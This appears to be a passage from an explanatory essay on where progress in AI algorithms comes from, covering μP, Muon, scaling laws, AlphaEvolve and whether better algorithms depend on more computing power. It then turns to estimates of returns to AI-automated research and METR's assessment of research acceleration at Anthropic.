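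Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offered an explanation based on the condition number, which compares how fast a network learns the easiest and the hardest patterns in its data. The number of training steps needed grows roughly in proportion to it. For a two-layer network with *n* random training examples of *d* numbers each, the paper proved that the condition number grows like *n*/*d* without a gate and *n*/*d*² with one. Its experiments also suggest that gates mainly speed up training rather than help networks handle new data. The theorem may explain why gates help, but it does not predict how much. Taken literally, the formulas imply a speedup of around *d*, which would be hundreds or thousands for a language model, while Shazeer's gate lowered the error by 2 to 3%.

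### Diffusion and state-space models

Theory came first for diffusion models, which generate images and video. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed them in 2015 using ideas from thermodynamics. If a program adds noise to an image in many small steps, eventually only noise is left. Mathematicians already knew that each step, if small enough, can be reversed by a step of the same simple form. A network can therefore learn to turn pure noise into a new image by removing a little noise at a time.

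The images were not impressive until about five years later, in 2020, when Jonathan Ho and colleagues got much better ones by training the network to predict the noise that had been added. The method came from theory, but they found by trial that the images looked better without the weights that the theory gave to the different steps. Dropping the weights made the model slightly worse by the theory's own measure.

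State-space models, which process long sequences, have a similar history. They use equations familiar from control engineering,

d*h*/d*t* = *Ah* + *Bx* and *y* = *Ch*,

where *x* is the input, *y* is the output and *h* is a running summary of the past. In 2020 Albert Gu and colleagues derived a matrix *A* that makes *h* store the best approximation of the past input by a polynomial. On a test in which the network sees a handwritten digit one pixel at a time, replacing a random *A* with the derived one raised accuracy from 60% to 98%. It is hard to imagine anyone finding that matrix by trial. Yet in Mamba, a 2023 model whose equations change with the input, random starting values for *A* did as well as values based on the theory.

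### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The clearest case of theory guiding practice is maximal update parametrization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2020. Developers have to choose a learning rate, and the best one changes with network size. They can try dozens of values on a small model, but not on one that costs millions of dollars to train.

The idea behind μP is that each training step should change a layer's output by about the same amount at every width. A unit in a layer of width *n* adds up *n* terms, each a weight multiplied by an input. The starting weights are random, so the terms partly cancel, and their sum grows only with √*n*. But training moves the weights in directions related to the inputs, so the changes reinforce each other, and their sum grows with *n*. The standard optimizer, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η,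 so the output changes by about η*n*. To keep this constant, η has to fall in proportion to the width:

η(*n*) = η(*n*₀) × *n*₀/*n*.

If the best learning rate for the inner layers is 0.01 at a width of 256, it should be about 0.0006 at a width of 4,096. With μP, developers can tune a small model and rescale its settings in this way for a model orders of magnitude larger.

The 0.01 still has to come from trial on the small model, because the rule cannot supply it. The rule is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the best learning rate for some newer optimizers still drifted at realistic widths, although they could correct most of the drift.

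The same reasoning changes a detail of the Transformer. Its attention layers compare words by multiplying two lists of *d* numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The designers divided this sum by √*d*, which is right if the lists are unrelated. Training makes them related, so μP divides by *d* instead. The √*d* came from one of the few calculations behind the Transformer, which brought one of the largest known gains in efficiency. Attention already existed, and the designers wanted a network that could process all the words of a text at once to make better use of parallel chips. They settled many of the details by comparing variants. The Transformer therefore came mainly from engineering and trial, though its designers had a clear goal.

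### Prediction without explanation

Scaling laws also carry results from small models to large ones, but researchers find them by fitting curves. In a simple form, the error of a language model falls as

*L* ∝ *C*^(−α),

where *C* is training compute. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05, in which case ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%. Researchers have proposed reasons for such curves, but developers take the exponent from experiments.

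These fits have been very useful but sometimes wrong. In 2020 OpenAI's fit implied that developers with more compute should spend most of it on larger models and only a little on more text. DeepMind's fit in 2022 implied that model size and text should grow equally, at about 20 tokens per weight. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of its earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better with about the same compute. Later researchers traced OpenAI's error to details of how it had set up and counted its small training runs, which no one could have detected from how well the curve fit the data.

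A scaling law is therefore a bit like the Wrights' wind-tunnel tables. It lets a designer predict results within the range of the measurements, and somewhat beyond it, without explaining them. It also applies only to the question it was fitted to answer. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), three recent open models were trained on about 480 to 700 tokens for each weight active at a time, probably in part because smaller models are cheaper to run.

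### Muon and the comparison of optimizers

The optimizer Muon came from both theory and trial. An optimizer computes how to change the weights from the gradient *G*, a table of how the error responds to each weight. Any such table can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths of its separate directions. Muon sets all the strengths to one and uses *UV*ᵀ, so a few strong directions no longer dominate the update.

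In 2024 Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed that Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, reduces to this rule if one leaves out its averaging over past steps. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) sets out their justification, which is that −*UV*ᵀ lowers the error fastest of all the small changes that stretch any input by at most a fixed factor.

Keller Jordan and others turned the rule into a practical optimizer in the training contest that Gundlach studied, where entrants could quickly see what helped. They found that a rough approximation of *UV*ᵀ was good enough, and that the output layer trained better with AdamW, the standard version of Adam, although the theory did not explain why. The order of operations also mattered. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried a similar optimizer that averaged the steps after equalizing the strengths instead of before, and it performed worse than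 a well-tuned older method.

*Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) notes that many theoretical papers followed Muon's success, but researchers still dispute why it works. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) reports that random strengths work just as well as the equal ones Muon uses. If so, Muon may be another method that people found with the help of a theory that doesn't explain why it works.

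New optimizers speed up training less than early reports suggested. Their inventors often claim that they train language models twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them with AdamW after carefully tuning each one. None was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup from the best ones shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights. Many of the original comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW. In one popular recipe, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast.

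Small mistakes matter a lot because error falls slowly as compute increases. With an exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in error is equivalent to a difference of 40% or more in compute. Even careful comparisons disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two other optimizers above Muon, a result that Wen and colleagues attribute largely to the study's smaller batches. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) found no significant advantage over AdamW, but it switched off several techniques that developers normally use.

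Qiu and colleagues suspected that Muon's gain had shrunk in larger models because those models were trained with the wrong settings. When they rescaled the learning rate with μP and reduced weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at each step) in proportion to width, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the wrong scaling, the gain quickly disappeared. Wen and colleagues saw their smallest gain in runs that used more text per weight than Qiu and colleagues did, so both results may be right. The speedup did not come from theory, but theory helped preserve it in larger models.

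Developers with a lot of money at stake seem convinced that the Muon optimizer works. They used it to train most of the weights in GLM-4.5, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the last of which trained on 45 trillion tokens without instability. But if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, Muon's 1.4-fold gain equals less than four months of progress. Most of that progress must come from other sources, including many other improvements of similar size.

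### Algorithms found by search

Trial and error can also be automated. In 2017 Google researchers used a program to search through combinations of simple functions and found Swish, the function in SwiGLU, which others had already proposed under another name. A later search produced Lion, an optimizer that uses only the signs of an average of past gradients. Its inventors reported that it beat Adam on many tasks, but in the comparison by Wen and colleagues it was close to a well-tuned AdamW. Results from automated searches, like those from manual trials, can look better than they are when the comparison is weak.

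AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better programs by having a language model propose changes to an existing one. An automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. It also made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by about 1%.

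Whether such a discovery counts as insight or computation depends on what one is measuring. In measurements of compute-equivalent gain, it counts as a better algorithm, no matter who or what found it. But that leaves out the computation spent on the search, which is part of where the gain came from. Computation alone was not enough, because people chose the problem and wrote the test, and the language model had learned from code that people wrote. DeepMind found that AlphaEvolve did worse with a smaller language model or without the repeated selection of the best programs.

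An automated search can do much of the trial and error, but it does not necessarily produce theoretical insight. Anyone can work through the algebra to prove that AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications give the right answer, but that proof does not show why 48 are enough or whether 47 would be.

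## Whether better algorithms depend on more computing power

AlphaEvolve needed a lot of computation to find its improvements, and human researchers may need it too. If people find or use better algorithms only because their machines get faster, hardware and algorithms are not separate causes, and log shares understate hardware's contribution.

The economist Robin Hanson raised the possibility that better algorithms depend on more computing power on his blog, Overcoming Bias, shortly before Grace published her survey. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, which hardly any other product had matched, yet algorithms seemed to have improved at a rate well within a factor of two of hardware's. Hanson found this odd because huge, tightly coordinated companies make chips, while algorithms come mostly from small groups who watch and copy one another.

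Like Barnett, he suspected that hardware drove both, because faster machines let researchers explore more ideas. He later added that researchers may already know better algorithms that have too much overhead to be worth using on small machines.

Karpathy's digit recognizer shows the difference between these two explanations. Training it with modern methods would have taken about 12 days on the 1989 workstation, so a researcher at the time could have trained the final version. But finding that version meant trying many others. A hundred runs would have taken over three years on the workstation, compared with about ten hours on Karpathy's laptop.

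Suppose that making hardware *H* times faster leads researchers to algorithms that are *H*^θ times more efficient. If hardware and algorithms each improved 1,000-fold and θ is one half, hardware's direct share of the total progress is 50% on a log scale. But without the faster machines, algorithms would have improved only about 32-fold, so 75% of the progress on that scale would not have happened.

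Hanson's explanation led him to predict that serial algorithms would improve more slowly while parallel ones kept up their pace, because processors were no longer getting much faster at doing one thing after another, though they could do more things at once. Linear programming fits this prediction fairly well. By Bixby's figures, machines improved 59% a year between 1988 and 2004 and algorithms 66%. By the figures of Koch and colleagues for 2001 to 2020, machines improved only 17% a year and algorithms 12%, and the most notable recent advance is a method for graphics chips. But algorithms may have improved more slowly simply because researchers had used up the best ideas for the older methods by 2001.

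The coincidence is also less striking than it looked in 2013, because Sherry and Thompson later found that families of algorithms had improved at very different rates.

Hanson also considered the reverse, that new algorithms make each generation of chips possible, but said this was not the story he had heard. Chip design does depend on algorithms to some extent. Engineers can't place and connect billions of transistors by hand, and they use satisfiability solvers to look for errors in a design before manufacture. Much of Dally's speedup came from shorter number formats, which also depend on algorithms. If hardware and algorithms speed each other up, the share of progress that would be lost without one and the share that would be lost without the other can add up to more than 100%.

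### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues examined whether better algorithms for language models depend on more computing power. They changed one part of a small Transformer at a time, such as its activation function, normalization or optimizer, and measured how much training compute it needed to reach a fixed error. Most changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of less than ten. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and networks that use only some of their weights for each token raised the total to about 76-fold. An earlier statistical estimate for 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold, about 290 times as large.

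Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger models. The team trained Transformers of several sizes and compared them with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But a Transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017 trailed a modern one by about the same amount at every size.

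A growing lead is what one would expect if error falls faster with compute for one network than for the other. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to *C*^(−*a*) for the LSTM and *C*^(−*b*) for the Transformer, with *b* larger than *a*. The compute-equivalent gain is then

*f*(*C*) = constant × *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*),

which keeps growing as *C* does. At the rates the team reports, ten times the compute slightly more than doubles the gain.

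The second scale-dependent change was Chinchilla's better balance between model size and the amount of training text. On small models, OpenAI's earlier recipe and Chinchilla's correction give similar results, but the earlier recipe falls further behind as compute grows. The revised version of the paper extends both trends to 2023, when a large training run took about 1.3 × 10²² operations.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Log share |
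|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Product | about 3,360× | |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. The total is about half the 6,930-fold gain in the paper's first version, and the earlier statistical estimate is 6.5 times larger than the total. Better data, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference. The figure for the better balance assumes that developers had been following OpenAI's recipe, which is unclear for many models.

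Whether algorithms improved faster than hardware also depends on the size of the model. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from algorithms may be only about 20-fold. Computing power that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, so for very small models, hardware may have improved more than algorithms.

### Progress compared with what?

Suppose a developer trains a modern Transformer every year, changing only the amount of compute, which grows about fourfold a year. Compared with an LSTM, the Transformer's efficiency appears to grow 63% a year, because its lead widens with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that compared with a slightly simpler Transformer that scales equally well, its advantage stays at twofold, so the growth rate is zero.

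Both measurements are correct. The first shows how much extra compute someone still using LSTMs would need, and the second shows that the developer has invented nothing new. But a study that uses the first to divide credit between algorithms and compute will count the 63% as algorithmic progress. On a log scale, it would attribute about a quarter of the yearly improvement to algorithms, even though only the computing budget had changed.

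One can therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress for years after researchers stop finding anything. It would also stop soon after the budget stopped growing.

### Extrapolating from small models

The main weakness of the 3,360-fold figure is that it comes from very small networks. In a review of the earlier version for Epoch AI, Ho notes that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the result extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The team fitted its curves only to runs above 10¹⁶ operations, which apparently leaves about a tenfold range of compute to determine the LSTM's slope.

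Over that distance, an error of a quarter in either direction in the difference between the two slopes would change the total gain roughly threefold. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain on a log scale, so that finding is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and few have tried as hard with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better tuning might narrow the gap. They also cite mixed evidence from other fields. One study of speech models found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs, but several studies found that changes in network design hardly affected the slope. At 2017 levels of compute, their extrapolation gives a 77-fold gain, close to the 60-fold gain that the earlier statistical study attributed to the Transformer. This makes a large error at moderate scales less likely,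 but is little evidence that the extrapolation holds from there to 2023 levels.

Even if this history is right, it may not show that better algorithms have to depend on more computing power. Developers expected their budgets to grow, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well on large machines. The Transformer's designers, for example, wanted a network that made better use of parallel chips. With fixed budgets, researchers might have put more effort into methods that save compute at any size, and found more of them. The contest to train a small GPT-2-style model gives some support to this idea, because its target is fixed and entrants have still improved efficiency by about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, by Gundlach's estimate.

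### Experiments as a bottleneck

A method that helps only large models is also hard to discover without them. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a review and small experiments by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago. On a GPT-2-style model with about 165 million weights, three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. Another method, multi-query attention, gave no gain in training. It reduces memory use, which became a problem only as models grew beyond the small ones on which researchers first tested the method in 2019.

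Josephson put the gain from the Transformer at 10- to 50-fold or more in large models, and suggested that methods that need a lot of compute may account for 99% of the historical gain. On a log scale, though, a 10- to 50-fold gain combined with a 3.5-fold gain makes up 65 to 76% of the total. That is still a majority, and not far from the shares that Gundlach and colleagues found.

Small tests can also make ideas look better than they are. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, training a model to reason before it answers would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of it.

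Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI might improve itself, doubts that the need for computing power is much of an obstacle to better algorithms. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 chips, far more than researchers had a few years earlier. Davidson is probably right that developers don't need to test every idea at full scale, but his evidence comes from a period when the computing power for small experiments was growing too.

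DeepSeek is a partial exception. US export controls restricted its access to chips, and its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about eleven times as many, on more powerful chips. The shortage evidently didn't stop DeepSeek from developing good algorithms and may have encouraged it to. But Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still a large run.

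### Returns to research

The dependence of algorithms on computing power matters most for forecasts of what will happen when AI systems do AI research. Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI finds better algorithms that in turn improve the AI, and progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. Hanson thought his explanation made huge gains from self-improving algorithms less likely, because further improvements in algorithms would require better hardware first.

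The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *R* is research effort,

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β),

where λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing by *A* shows that efficiency grows at the rate *R*^λ/*A*^β. With constant research effort, growth slows down as the easy ideas run out.

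If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency lets the chips run twice as many automated researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A* and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning that the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, exceed one. At *r* = 1, each doubling of total research effort doubles efficiency, which is just enough to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate.

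Historical data give an estimate of *r*. If efficiency has grown steadily, *r* is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, both in logarithms. If both tripled every year, *r* is one. If efficiency really grew tenfold, which is Ho's best guess, *r* is about 2.1. Tadepalli collects several published estimates:

| Field | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
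| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

These estimates are too high if part of the measured progress came from larger training runs. Suppose efficiency seems to triple each year, but a gain of 63% a year comes only from using the same Transformer at larger scales. Research then accounts for a 1.84-fold gain each year, and the estimated returns fall from 1 to about 0.56.

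The threshold is harder to reach when research requires experiments. One simple assumption is that research effort is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If automated labor grows with efficiency but the compute for experiments stays fixed, *r* has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The limit is stricter if labor can't make up for a lack of experiments at all, because extra researchers would soon be able to do nothing except wait for results.

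Nobody knows how well researchers' work and computing power can replace each other in improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report that the main attempt to estimate this, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, was inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. This suggests that experiments are valuable, but a company with plenty of chips might also run many it doesn't need.

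### Revised thresholds

Two papers from autumn 2026 revise the simple model, partly because AI so far does only some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better AI model has to raise research productivity. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. If returns to research are one, research effort has to double in response, or rise by roughly 15% per point.

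Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. That would mean each point raised their productivity by about 9%, which is well below the threshold, and the engineers' figure is probably too high. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may have added more per point.

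Tadepalli's model has two conditions for an explosion, because AI can speed up research by doing more kinds of tasks or by doing the same tasks with less computation. If AI only comes to need less computation, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If it only learns new tasks, the fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more of them. Both kinds of returns must therefore exceed one. His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both were above one in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

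Neither paper settles how much computing power limits research. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include it in their general model, but their 15% threshold assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. Accounting for either limit would probably make an explosion less likely than these calculations imply.

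Ho also came to think it less likely after reviewing the evidence, though he doesn't rule it out. Better training data might raise capability without larger training runs. In February 2026 he noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

### Research at Anthropic

More direct evidence came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not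 explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

METR's team saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Of the team's findings, this one bears most on whether better algorithms depend on more computing power, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

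Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the work researchers get done, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. If computing power and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labor and experiments matter equally in finding algorithms, tripling the rate without more experiments takes nine times as much labor. Ideas also get used up faster, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be speeding up researchers about tenfold. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the speedup at about twelvefold.

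That calculation assumes the compute for experiments did not grow faster than before. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it probably did, because a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of chips. Tadepalli calculates that counting the extra experiments reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. As a rough check, if labor and experiments grew by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of the effect on a log scale under the assumption above, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

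If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's faster progress is partly another case of more computing power producing better algorithms. But he argues from what the company had reason to do, without figures for what it did. METR's assessment shows that research can speed up a great deal while a company's stock of chips is growing, but not whether it would keep speeding up with a fixed stock.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies test this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would add little without more computing power, automated researchers would probably face the same limit.
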